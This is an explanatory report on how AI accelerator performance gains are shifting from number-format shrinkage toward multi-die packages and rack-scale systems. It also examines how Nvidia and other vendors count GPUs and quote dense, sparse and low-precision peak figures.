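# The shift of AI accelerator performance gains from single chips to rack-scale systems

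## Dies, packages, racks and number formats

An AI accelerator is a chip built mainly for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large matrices. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most widely used accelerators, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are a well-known alternative. Between 2012 and 2024, the peak speed of Nvidia's leading GPU rose about five-thousandfold. The largest factor was a change in how the chips store numbers, from 32 binary digits (bits) per number to 4. Few bits remain to remove, and manufacturers now get more of their gains by joining several silicon dies into a package and dozens of packages into a rack. The performance of such a machine depends heavily on how quickly data moves between its parts.

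### From die to cluster

A die is a single piece of silicon, cut from a wafer, that carries circuits. Its area cannot exceed the reticle limit of about 858 square millimetres, the largest field a lithography machine can print in one exposure. A package is the unit that a manufacturer solders to a board. It holds one or more compute dies and, beside them, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store the model's numbers while the dies work on them. "GPU" here means a package. Nvidia's Blackwell-generation B200 and B300 each contain two compute dies, as does their successor, Rubin.

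A server typically holds eight GPUs along with ordinary processors. Racks hold servers, and a cluster consists of many racks. The fastest links between GPUs, which Nvidia calls NVLink, join a limited number of them so tightly that they can work almost as one device. This group of GPUs is called a scale-up domain. A slower general network, called the scale-out network, joins the domains into a cluster. The scale-up domain used to be limited to a single server. In a rack-scale system, a rack designed and sold as one machine, it usually includes every GPU in the rack.

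Each step outward lowers the bandwidth (the data moved per second) and raises the delay before data arrives. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the steps inside a B300 package in *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs*. *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) gives figures for the steps between B200 GPUs.

| Where the data is | Bandwidth | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cache on the same die | 7,593 GB/s | 136 nanoseconds |
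| HBM attached to the same die | 3,628 GB/s | 295 nanoseconds |
| HBM attached to the other die in the package | 2,646 GB/s | 489 nanoseconds |
| Another GPU in the server, over NVLink | 672 GB/s | 2–4 microseconds |
| A GPU in another server, over the network | 49 GB/s | 16–20 microseconds |

The first three rows describe reads by the processors of one die, and the last two describe transfers between whole GPUs, so they are only roughly comparable. When all the processors of a B300 read from the memory of both dies at once, they reach 6,975 GB/s, about ten times the NVLink figure and 140 times the network figure. Bandwidth drops less steeply in Nvidia's specifications for Rubin, which list 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth per GPU, 3 TB/s over NVLink and 0.45 TB/s over the network.

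### Splitting a model over accelerators

These differences matter because large models do not fit in one package. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, or weights, which fill 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Towards Scale-Up Networking* that holding them takes at least 13 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

Engineers split the work in four ways, usually in combination. Data parallelism gives each group of accelerators its own copy of the model and its own share of the data. In training, the groups must combine their computed corrections to the weights. Pipeline parallelism assigns successive layers of the model to different groups, each of which passes its results to the next. Tensor parallelism divides the matrix multiplications within a layer, so the accelerators must repeatedly combine partial results. Expert parallelism applies to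 mixture-of-experts models, which send each token (a word or piece of a word) through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. The experts sit on different accelerators, so tokens must travel to them and back at every expert layer.

Inference, the running of a trained model, has two phases. In prefill, the accelerators process the whole prompt at once, which involves large matrices and large messages. In decode, they produce the answer token by token, and each token has to wait for the one before. Each decode step involves little arithmetic, but it reads the weights from memory again and sends many small messages. For Llama 3.1 405B, Xu and colleagues report that a prefill batch of 8,192 tokens produces a block of 268 megabytes that the accelerators must combine, compared with 33 kilobytes for one token in decode. But that token passes through 126 layers. If each layer needs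 two exchanges, a token may take 10 to 25 milliseconds, and communication may use a tenth of that time, then each exchange has 4 to 10 microseconds. NVLink can meet this limit, though it needs good software. *Every μs Matters* (Shen, Korzh and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting the time to sum a small message across four Blackwell GPUs from 11.0 microseconds to 2.37. A network with a delay of 16 microseconds is too slow to meet the limit.

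### How peak speed adds up

The usual measure of an accelerator's arithmetic is its peak number of floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) in a given number format. The peak is "dense" if it counts no credit for skipping zeros. It is a product of four terms:

dense peak FLOP/s = units per die × operations per unit per clock cycle × clock rate × dies

US export controls multiply the same rate by the bit length of the operation. On an Nvidia GPU, the relevant units are the tensor cores, circuits that multiply small matrices. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) report in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the first tensor cores, in the Volta generation of 2017, each performed 64 multiply-and-add steps per cycle, which count as 128 operations. Volta's V100 had 640 tensor cores on one die and a clock of about 1.53 gigahertz, so its peak was 640 × 128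 × 1.53 billion, or about 125 trillion operations per second.

Rubin has 896 tensor cores on its two dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference*. That is 448 per die, fewer than the V100 had. Yet its dense peak with 4-bit numbers is 35,000 trillion operations per second, or 200 times as many per tensor core as in the V100. A somewhat faster clock explains little of this increase, and nearly all of it comes from more operations per core per cycle. With 16-bit numbers, which the V100 also used, each Rubin tensor core is about 23 times as fast, and the move to 4-bit numbers accounts for the remaining factor of nearly nine.

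Larger matrix instructions account for much of the 23. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024), by Nvidia's chief scientist, puts the energy used to fetch and decode one instruction at about 30 picojoules on an older manufacturing process. A 16-bit multiply-and-add uses 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead is twenty times the energy used for the arithmetic. For an instruction that multiplies whole matrices, the overhead is about a fifth of the energy used for the arithmetic.

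### From 32 bits to 4

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its magnitude, and a mantissa that holds its significant digits. Halving the number's length in bits halves the memory it occupies and the traffic needed to move it. It also shrinks the multiplier, which in a textbook design is a grid with one cell for each pair of significant bits. A 32-bit floating-point number (FP32) has 24 significant bits and needs 576 cells, while FP16 needs 121, the common form of FP8 needs 16, and FP4 needs 4. The surrounding circuits shrink much less, so in practice each halving has about doubled the operations per second from similar silicon. Nvidia's H100 reaches a dense peak of 1 petaFLOP/s (a thousand trillion operations per second) in FP16 and 2 in FP8, according to Dally.

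| Nvidia generation | Year | Format added |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 2006 | FP32 |
| Pascal | 2016 | FP16 (in tensor cores from Volta, 2017) |
| Turing | 2018 | 8-bit integers in tensor cores |
| Ampere | 2020 | TF32 (19 bits) and BF16, a 16-bit variant |
| Hopper | 2022 | FP8 |
| Blackwell | 2024 | FP6 and FP4 |
| Rubin | 2026 | none shorter than FP4 |

The doubling is a rule of thumb. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the B300 is 3.1 times as fast in FP4 as in FP8, and Rubin is more than four times as fast in FP8 as in FP16. These ratios presumably reflect how much silicon Nvidia gave each format. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that, compared with FP32, accelerators ran on average 8 times as fast in FP16, 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers and 18 times as fast with 4-bit integers, partly because the shorter formats had dedicated matrix circuits.

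Dally's slides give an estimated breakdown of the five-thousandfold gain by cause. Number formats contributed a factor of 16 to 32, complex instructions about 12.5, better manufacturing processes 2.5 to 3, and skipping zeros and larger die area about 2 each.

### Why the next halving gives less

Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that gains from shorter numbers can continue, and simple counting supports them. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number is a single bit. Even if each doubled the speed, the total gain would be fourfold, compared with eightfold from the first three, and there are good reasons to expect less.

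An FP4 number can take only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 (*AutoEMatic*, 2026). The largest is 12 times the smallest above zero, which is far too narrow a range for the values inside a language model. Chips therefore group the numbers into blocks and store a shared scale factor with each block. Small values that share a block with a large one still end up as zero. In *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026), researchers at Meta found that this happened to 20% of activations (the intermediate results of a model) in blocks of 32, and to 13% in blocks of 16. A 2-bit format makes this problem worse because it has only four codes.

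The scale factors also take up memory. Nvidia's version of FP4, called NVFP4, adds an 8-bit scale to every 16 numbers, so each number takes 4.5 bits. A 2-bit format with the same scales would take 2.5 bits per number, reducing memory traffic by a factor of 1.8. If the coarser numbers needed a scale for every 8, each would take 3 bits and the factor would be 1.5. Precise scales also take up chip area. The Meta researchers estimate that the kind NVFP4 uses makes a tensor core 12.6% larger than one restricted to powers of two. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Inference* (2026) describes a rival 4-bit format that adds about a third as much circuit area as NVFP4 does and was more accurate in the paper's tests. This improves on NVFP4 but does not make it any easier to halve the number of bits again.

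Shrinking a tensor core's multipliers does not shrink its adders, which sum thousands of products into running totals that need many more bits than the inputs. *Precision-Scalable Microscaling Datapaths with Optimized Reduction Tree for Efficient NPU Integration* (2025) reports that most designs still keep these totals in FP32. An FP4 multiplier grid has only 4 cells, which leaves little more to save, so the adders are a more promising target. *MIAO* (2026) reports that cutting the mantissa of the running totals from 7 bits to 5, with 8-bit inputs, reduced the area of an arithmetic array by 12.7% and its energy use by 13.9%, useful savings that are still far short of a doubling.

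Even at four bits, complete programs speed up less than the tensor cores do. Going from 16 bits to 4 might be expected to give a fourfold speedup. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained a model of 8 billion parameters and measured 18,800 tokens per second per GPU in BF16, 27,600 with Nvidia's own FP4 software and 37,900 with the fastest custom version, which is at best about twice the BF16 speed. Much of the shortfall came from the work of computing the scales and packing the numbers. Attention, the part of a model that relates tokens to one another, is even harder to speed up because it relies on exponentials, which tensor cores do not compute. In *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026), Hu sped up a complete training step by at most 1.14 times, and every training run that used the open 4-bit format MXFP4 for two of attention's main inputs diverged.

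Some recent work does find gains below four bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) considers a fixed memory budget for inference, which can hold either many low-precision weights or fewer high-precision ones. The best choice was to use the lowest precision that remained stable and fill the saved memory with more weights. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) fitted equations that predict the loss of models trained at 1, 2, 4 and 6 bits, and the fit was close even at 1 bit. *Where, When, and How Many Bits?* (2026) shows for a simplified form of training that low precision need not limit the accuracy a model can reach, although the error falls more slowly as computation grows. Ternary models use only the weights −1, 0 and 1, or about 1.58 bits per weight. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) cites examples from Prism ML and OpenBMB. *TernaryLM* (2026) describes a model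 of only 132 million parameters, trained on simple synthetic stories, and leaves larger models and faster ternary code to future work. Dally expected in 2024 that better number formats, sparsity and data movement would together bring another factor of ten.

This work is a serious reason to expect smaller and cheaper models, but a weaker reason to expect faster chips, since most of the benefit lies in storing and moving weights. That speeds up decode, where reading the weights takes much of the time, but a chip's peak dense throughput rises only if the manufacturer also builds circuits for the shorter format. Training may benefit last. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the best precision rises with the computing budget, which would make the largest training runs the least suited to very short numbers. Earlier scaling laws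 did not predict this, and the question is open. Training a frontier-sized model on 2-bit or ternary hardware without loss of quality would show that the prediction is wrong, and would give single chips at least one more large performance gain.

Without such a step, the number of dies is the term in the peak formula with the most room to grow. Better manufacturing can still fit more arithmetic units on a die, but Dally credits it with only about a threefold gain in twelve years, and die area is close to its limit.

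## How vendors count GPUs and quote peak performance

As manufacturers add dies to their products, it matters more whether a quoted speed is for a die, a package or a rack. The speed also depends on the number format and on whether the chip skips zeros. The rack version of Nvidia's B200 has a peak of 1.25 petaFLOP/s per die with 16-bit numbers and no skipped zeros, and 20 petaFLOP/s per package with 4-bit numbers and skipped zeros. Both figures are correct, although the second is 16 times the first.

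### Skipped zeros and short formats

Since the Ampere generation of 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip zeros that follow a fixed pattern called 2:4 structured sparsity. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that at least two of every four neighbouring values must be zero. The tensor core then does half the multiplications, so its peak performance doubles. Nvidia's headline FP16 figure for the H100, 1,979 trillion operations per second, assumes this pattern. The dense figure, which assumes no zeros are skipped, is 989 trillion.

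Trained models rarely contain zeros in this arrangement, so engineers have to force half of the values to zero, which reduces accuracy. Writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) say that no one uses the feature. In *Vera Rubin*, Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026) describe its adoption as minimal, especially in low-precision formats. They also report that AMD dropped it from the 8-, 6- and 4-bit block formats of its MI355X accelerator to save chip area. AMD would probably not have given up a doubled advertised peak if its customers had relied on the feature, so the dense peak is the better basis for comparison.

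Finding the dense peak takes some care. A technical post by Nvidia lists FP4 speeds as "dense | sparse", while the company's page for the DGX B300 server lists them as "sparse | dense". For its GB300 NVL72 rack, Nvidia gives two FP4 figures, 1,440 and 1,080 petaFLOP/s, but only one for FP8 (720) and one for FP16 (360). The FP8 and FP16 figures work out to 10 and 5 petaFLOP/s for each of the rack's 72 GPUs, which are sparse rates. Comparing the dense FP4 figure with the sparse FP8 figure makes FP4 look 1.5 times as fast, when the dense ratio is 3. The term "8-bit" is also ambiguous, because the same rack reaches only 24 quadrillion operations per second with 8-bit integers, a thirtieth of its FP8 rate.

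Vendors also tend to quote performance in the shortest number format a chip supports, which exaggerates progress between generations. Nvidia describes the B300 as 7.5 times as fast as the H100, but this compares 15 petaFLOP/s in FP4 with 2 petaFLOP/s in FP8. Del Sozzo and colleagues make the same objection to "Huang's law", a rule of thumb about rapid GPU performance growth, named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The law mixes formats from FP16 down to FP4, and the resulting rate of progress is nearly double what they find. They find that performance in dense FP16 alone doubled every 1.43 years.

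### Bandwidth in one direction or two

Nvidia quotes NVLink bandwidth as the sum of both directions, so a Blackwell GPU's 1.8 TB/s is 900 GB/s out and 900 GB/s in. Patel and colleagues point out that network engineers normally quote one direction, and in bits. A network card rated at 800 gigabits per second moves 100 GB/s each way. A reader who converts the bits to bytes but overlooks the second direction would think NVLink is 18 times as fast as the card, when it is 9 times as fast. The same correction applies to measurements. The 672 GB/s between two B200s in the previous section is about 75% of the one-way peak, but only 37% of the advertised figure.

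Rack totals add up these two-way figures for every GPU. In the Vera Rubin NVL72, the rack that follows Blackwell's, 72 GPUs at 3.6 TB/s each total about 260 TB/s. This counts each transfer between GPUs twice, once when one GPU sends it and once when another receives it. Dion Harris, a senior director at Nvidia, called the 260 TB/s "more bandwidth than the entire global internet", according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026).

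### NVL72, NVL144 and NVL576

The number in a name such as NVL72 is the number of GPUs in one scale-up domain. Nvidia has changed what it counts as a GPU, so the same number can refer to very different machines.

| Name | Announced | Packages | Compute dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | March 2024 | 72 | 144 |
| HGX B300 NVL16 | March 2025 | 8 | 16 |
| Vera Rubin NVL144 | March 2025 | 72 | 144 |
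| Rubin Ultra NVL576, one rack | March 2025 | 144 | 576 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | January 2026 | 72 | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144, one rack | March 2026 | 144 | 576 at four per package |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576, eight racks | March 2026 | 576 | 2,304 at four per package |

When Nvidia announced the GB200 NVL72 in March 2024, it counted each package as one GPU. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, reversed this at the company's GTC conference on 18 March 2025. According to Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, he said it had been wrong to call Blackwell's two-die package one GPU because "it screws up all the link nomenclature". Nvidia would now count each die as a GPU, since NVLink connects to dies and the way Nvidia assembles them into packages could change. Blackwell would keep its old name. The next rack became the Vera Rubin NVL144, although it would still hold 72 packages. The Rubin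 Ultra NVL576, planned for 2027, would hold 144 packages of four dies each.

There was a reasonable case for this change. In the same speech, Huang said the four largest cloud companies had bought 1.3 million Hopper GPUs in 2024 and already 1.8 million Blackwell packages in early 2025. Futuriom's *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (2025) notes that those packages contained 3.6 million dies. Purchases therefore grew 1.4-fold counted in packages and 2.8-fold counted in dies. Dense FP16 capacity grew at least threefold, so the number of dies was the better guide to how much computing power the companies had bought.

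But other specifications still referred to packages. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* (2025) divided the Rubin Ultra rack's memory bandwidth, 4.6 petabytes per second, by 576 GPUs. The result, 8 TB/s per die, seemed to be a step back from Rubin's 13 TB/s only because Nvidia had given the Rubin figure for a package of two dies. A Rubin Ultra package, with four dies, would have had 32 TB/s.

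Nvidia did not apply the new rule consistently to Blackwell either. The liquid-cooled rack with B300 GPUs was still called the GB300 NVL72, where 72 is the number of packages, but the air-cooled server with B300s became the HGX B300 NVL16. ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA HGX B300 NVL16 is Massively Different* explains that 16 is the number of compute dies. Patel and colleagues instead understood the design as sixteen single-die packages mounted in pairs on eight modules, which would have made the number correct under either rule. Nvidia's technical post, updated in September 2025, describes the HGX B300 as an eight-GPU system and the B300 as one GPU with two dies.

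The definition could also affect the price of software, because Nvidia licenses AI Enterprise, its software suite for running AI models, per GPU, even when several GPUs share a card. Nvidia's *Pricing* lists it at $4,500 per GPU per year. An eight-package server would therefore cost $36,000 a year to license if each package counts as a GPU, or $72,000 if each of its 16 dies does. Nvidia later described the same server as an eight-GPU system, which suggests that the lower figure applies.

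Nvidia went back to counting packages. Chu and colleagues date the change to late December 2025, and Nvidia used the name Vera Rubin NVL72 in its press release of 5 January 2026. Harris explained to journalists that Nvidia was "just being consistent with how we've deployed and talked about it for Blackwell", according to CRN Asia. The hardware still had 72 packages and 144 compute dies.

At GTC in March 2026, Nvidia changed what the names NVL144 and NVL576 meant, according to *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026). NVL144 now meant 144 Rubin Ultra packages in Kyber, a denser rack that Nvidia had first shown the year before. NVL576 meant eight racks of the older kind, with 72 packages each. A later system, NVL1152, would connect eight Kyber racks and use Feynman, the generation after Rubin. If Rubin Ultra keeps the four dies per package that Nvidia announced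 in 2025, an NVL144 under the 2026 naming has four times as many compute dies as one under the 2025 naming.

Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, notes that Nvidia dropped the earlier Rubin name without comment, and found it hard to tell how much the Kyber rack had shrunk. Lockwood counted half as many compute blades on the prototypes on display as in 2025, with four GPU sockets per blade in both years, which would halve the total. But Patel and colleagues report two packages per blade in the first design and four in the second, so the total stays at 144. Nvidia's first name for the rack supports their count, since 576 dies at four per package make 144 packages. Lockwood also suspects that Nvidia was still counting dies rather than packages when it described an eight-rack Blackwell prototype as an NVL576. The racks in the photograph have room for only 288 packages, which contain 576 dies.

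### How Google, AMD and Huawei count

All three companies count packages in their main specifications, but they differ in what they add up. Google calls a package a chip and often leads with the total for a pod, a large group of chips on one dedicated network. Its 2025 Ironwood TPU has two compute dies and a dense FP8 peak of 4.6 petaFLOP/s per chip, and a full pod of 9,216 chips reaches 42.5 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is a thousand petaFLOP/s). Google announced this as more than 24 times the speed of El Capitan, then the fastest supercomputer. But El Capitan's 1.7 exaFLOP/s was for 64-bit arithmetic, so much of the difference came from the number format. Google's software treats each Ironwood chip as two devices, one per die.

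Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 contains 384 Ascend 910C packages with two dies each. Huawei quotes about 300 petaFLOP/s for it in dense 16-bit arithmetic, since the 910C does not support FP8 or FP4. That is 1.7 times the GB300 rack's 180 petaFLOP/s on the same basis, although the Huawei system uses more than five times as many packages. It is only about a fifth of the GB300 rack's highest FP4 figure, 1,440 petaFLOP/s, but that comparison mixes different number formats.

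Compute dies differ too much between vendors to serve as a universal unit. AMD's MI300X package contains eight of them, and Patel and colleagues joked in 2025 that under Huang's rule AMD could have advertised an ordinary eight-package server as 64 GPUs. Because each die is small, the package's dense FP16 peak of 1.3 petaFLOP/s comes to only 0.16 per die, compared with 0.99 for the H100's single die. This difference reflects how AMD divides its silicon much more than the quality of that silicon. Per-die comparisons work for recent Nvidia GPUs because Nvidia makes each compute die about as large as the reticle limit allows. For other vendors, die area is a safer basis for comparison.

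### FP4 on the B300 and Rubin

The B200's dense peak doubles as usual, from 5 petaFLOP/s in FP8 to 10 in FP4. The B300 also reaches 5 in FP8, but 15 in FP4. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia removed many of the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and AI does not, and used the space for short formats. They mention both FP4 and FP6 circuits, but Nvidia's rack specifications list the same rate for FP6 as for FP8, so only FP4 became faster. Nvidia left the sparse FP4 peak at 20, so skipping zeros now adds a third to the dense rate instead of doubling it. A program that computes in FP8 or BF16 has the same peak arithmetic speed on a B300 as on a B200, but it gets more memory and faster exponentials for attention.

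Rubin has two FP4 figures because Nvidia replaced the 2:4 pattern with a different way of skipping zeros. Nvidia labels the dense peak of 35 petaFLOP/s as the training figure and 50 petaFLOP/s as the inference figure. The higher figure depends on a compression engine in the chip. According to Chu and colleagues, the engine finds and removes zeros anywhere in the data passing through it. It does not turn any other value into zero, so the model's accuracy does not suffer, and programmers do not have to prepare the model in advance. The speed stays close to 35 petaFLOP/s when the data contain few zeros and approaches 50 only when they contain many.

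This makes the new method more useful than 2:4 sparsity, and Chu and colleagues expect it to be more widely adopted. They add that many engineers remain sceptical and that the 50 petaFLOP/s figure may turn out to be purely marketing. Until measurements on ordinary models settle this, 35 petaFLOP/s is the figure to compare with other dense peaks.

Older reports do not make this distinction. In March 2025, Patel and colleagues described Rubin's 50 petaFLOP/s as dense, and Tom's Hardware described its rack total of 3.6 exaFLOP/s the same way. *GTC 2025 recap* (Lockwood, 2025) accordingly listed 25 petaFLOP/s of dense FP4 for each Rubin die, compared with 7.5 for a B300 die. The dense figure that Nvidia gave in 2026 works out to 17.5 per Rubin die, which lowers the gain over the B300 from 3.3-fold to 2.3-fold. Forecasts that rely on the 2025 figures overstate Rubin's dense speed by 43%.

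### Four Nvidia GPUs on one basis

A headline peak is the product of four factors:

headline peak = dense FP16 peak per die × dies × format factor × credit for zeros

The format factor is the dense peak in the headline format divided by the dense peak in FP16. For the H100 in FP8, the product is 0.99 × 1 × 2 × 2, or about 4 petaFLOP/s. For Rubin in FP4, the product is 2.0 × 2 × 8.75 × 1.43, or 50 petaFLOP/s.

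The next table gives the dense peaks per package in petaFLOP/s, with the FP16 peak per die in the last column. The B200 appears twice because it is about 11% faster in racks, where Nvidia allows it more power than in eight-GPU servers.

| GPU | Compute dies | FP4 | FP8 | FP16 | FP16 per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, in a server | 1 | none | 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| B200, in a server | 2 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 1.13 |
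| B200, in a rack | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| B300, in a rack | 2 | 15 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Rubin, in a rack | 2 | 35 | 17.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Dense FP16 speed grew about 2.3-fold per package from H100 servers to B200 servers, but only about 1.1-fold per die. Most of the improvement came from the B200's second die. Even in the faster rack version of the B200, the gain per die is less than 1.3-fold.

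Dividing each factor for one GPU by the same factor for the other shows how much that factor contributes to the headline gain. The rest of the gain is growth in dense FP16 speed per die.

| Step | Headline gain | Format | Zeros | Dies | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to B200, in servers (sparse FP8 to sparse FP4) | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| B200 to B300, in racks (dense FP4 to dense FP4) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
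| B200 to Rubin, in racks (dense FP4 to compressed FP4) | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| H100 to Rubin (dense FP8 to compressed FP4) | 25 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The B300's entire gain falls under "format" because Nvidia sped up only FP4, even though the B200 uses the same format. Programs that can use FP4 benefit from such gains, but the gains also take up silicon, as the B300's missing 64-bit circuits show. The format column therefore reflects how Nvidia allocates silicon as well as the benefit of shorter numbers.

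Nvidia's claim that Rubin is five times as fast as Blackwell compares Rubin's compressed figure with the B200's dense one. Against the B300's dense figure, the gain is 3.3-fold using Rubin's compressed figure and 2.3-fold using its dense one. In the blog post *Vera Rubin NVL72*, which separates Nvidia's specifications from its claims, chuanli11 estimates that most existing programs will run 1.5 to 2 times as fast on a Vera Rubin rack as on a GB300 rack. This estimate, which rests partly on a 1.6-fold increase in transistors, is much closer to the 2.3-fold dense gain than to Nvidia's fivefold claim.

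The same method works for rack totals. In the 2025 speech, Huang said that the computing speed of a scale-up domain had grown 68-fold from Hopper to Blackwell. Nvidia's specifications give the same ratio between eight H100s in dense FP8, at 15.8 petaFLOP/s, and 72 B300s in dense FP4, at 1,080 petaFLOP/s. A factor of 9 comes from the larger number of packages, 3 from the change in number format, and 2 from the second die in each package. The remaining factor of 1.26 comes from improvements to each die.

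Dense FP16 speed roughly quadrupled per package and doubled per die in the four years from the H100 to Rubin. It therefore doubled about every two years per package and every four years per die, both slower than the 1.43-year doubling time that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the longer period up to 2025. FP16 may understate what Nvidia could have achieved, because the company deliberately focused on lower-precision formats. Chu and colleagues report that Rubin's tensor cores do twice as much work per clock cycle as Blackwell's in FP4 and FP8, but no more in BF16.

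They attribute the rest of Rubin's FP4 gain to 40% more processors and a 25% faster clock. Together these would raise FP16 speed 1.75-fold, somewhat more than the 1.6-fold they report. Rubin draws up to 2,300 watts, compared with 1,200 for the B200 in a rack, so a good deal of the improvement per die comes with higher power consumption.

Some of Rubin's apparent gain per die also comes from additional silicon. Nvidia moved the input and output circuits, which handle NVLink and other connections, from the compute dies to separate small dies in the same package. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that this might free 20–30% of each compute die's area for more processors. The table counts only the two compute dies in both Blackwell and Rubin, so the gain from adding the small dies appears as an improvement in the compute dies.

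## Packages with several dies

Most of the B200's gain over the H100 in dense FP16 speed comes from its second die. Nvidia could not have put the same circuits on one larger die, because the H100's die already came close to the reticle limit. Joining several dies in a package gets around that limit and avoids some of the waste of very large dies. But unlike a shorter number format, each added die needs its own silicon, memory and power.

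### Where the reticle limit comes from

The most advanced lithography machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The light reflects off a patterned plate, called a mask or reticle, and a set of mirrors shrinks the image fourfold onto the wafer. The pattern can occupy 104 by 132 mm of the six-inch-square mask, so its image on the wafer is at most 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres. The machine repeats this exposure across the wafer, and a die normally has to fit inside one exposure.

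The newest machines print finer details but expose only half the area at a time. The smallest line they can print is proportional to the wavelength of the light divided by the numerical aperture (NA), a measure of the range of angles over which the optics collect light. At a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, an NA of 0.33 gives lines of about 13 nanometres, and an NA of 0.55 gives lines of about 8. SPIE's *Improving the resolution of extreme-UV lithography scanners*, by engineers at ASML, which builds the machines, and Zeiss, which makes the optics, explains why the area is smaller. A wider range of angles at the wafer requires a wider range at the mask, where the incoming and reflected beams would then overlap. Tilting the beams further apart separates them, but the raised pattern on the mask then casts shadows that spoil the contrast. The engineers instead shrank the image eightfold in one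 direction, which halves the angles at the mask in that direction. Because the mask stays the same size, the exposure field shrinks to 26 by 16.5 mm, or 429 square millimetres.

Larger masks would restore the full field. ASML and the Taiwanese company TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's dies, plan a pilot line for 12-inch masks by 2031 and expect the machines to be ready for advanced production by 2033 (ASML and TSMC, 2026). According to Braun's *Larger Masks Are Expected to Pave the Way for High-NA EUV*, this would allow dies of up to about 800 square millimetres. But TSMC intends to start high-NA production in 2030 with six-inch masks, according to The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML's plan for bigger masks*. For about three years, its customers would therefore have to keep high-NA dies below 429 square millimetres or have TSMC stitch two exposures together. ASML and Intel are developing such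 stitching, which Braun notes requires very precise alignment where the fields meet.

### Why large dies are expensive

Even below the reticle limit, large dies waste silicon. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, and a larger die is more likely to contain one. If a single defect ruins a die, the share of good dies, called the yield, is approximately

yield = e^(−area × defect density)

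AnandTech's *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* put the defect density of TSMC's N5 process at 0.10 to 0.11 per square centimetre in 2020. Blackwell's 4NP process belongs to the same family. The table assumes a density of 0.1 per square centimetre.

| Die area (mm²) | Yield | Wafer area used per good die (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 111 |
| 429 | 65% | 659 |
| 858 | 42% | 2,024 |
| 1,716 (hypothetical) | 18% | 9,544 |

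Each good die at the reticle limit of 858 square millimetres uses three times as much wafer as a good die half its size. If a machine could print a die of twice the limit, each good one would use 9,544 square millimetres of wafer, compared with 4,047 for two good dies at the limit. The saving depends on testing the dies before assembly, because two untested dies would both work only 18% of the time, the same yield as the single large die.

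The formula is too pessimistic for GPUs, which consist largely of identical processors and can work without some of them. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* counts 124 processors on each Rubin die in Nvidia's diagram, of which Nvidia appears to enable only 112. A defect in one of the 12 spares, or in a processor that a spare can replace, does not ruin the die. If processors took up half of an 858-square-millimetre die, and spares made up for every defect in them, the yield would rise from 42% to 65%.

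New manufacturing processes have more defects, so smaller dies suit them better. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for packages with several dies, assumes 0.5 defects per square centimetre for a 3-nanometre process. At that density, the simple formula gives a yield of 1.4% at the reticle limit. The model also includes the cost of placing each die in the package, which becomes substantial when there are many dies. The cheapest die size therefore depends on the process, its maturity and the method of assembly.

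### Inside a Blackwell package

TSMC assembles Blackwell's two dies with a method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TSMC tests the dies and bonds them and the HBM stacks to an interposer, a thin layer of fine wiring. It then bonds the interposer to a substrate, a small circuit board that connects the package to the main board. A metal lid spreads the heat and helps keep the package flat.

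Early interposers were single pieces of silicon. TSMC says in its 2024 annual report that these grew from 1 to 3.3 times the reticle size in a decade, and that it has moved its development effort to CoWoS-L. CoWoS-L, which Blackwell uses, replaces most of the silicon with cheaper material and places small silicon bridges only where neighbouring dies need dense wiring.

A bad bond can ruin parts that worked before assembly. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) therefore multiplies the yield of bonding the dies to the interposer by the yield of bonding the interposer to the substrate. A B300 has ten main parts on its interposer, two compute dies and eight HBM stacks. For 98% of such packages to work, each part must attach successfully about 99.8% of the time, assuming nothing else goes wrong. At the same rate, about 94% of packages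 with 30 parts would work, and each failure would waste three times as many parts.

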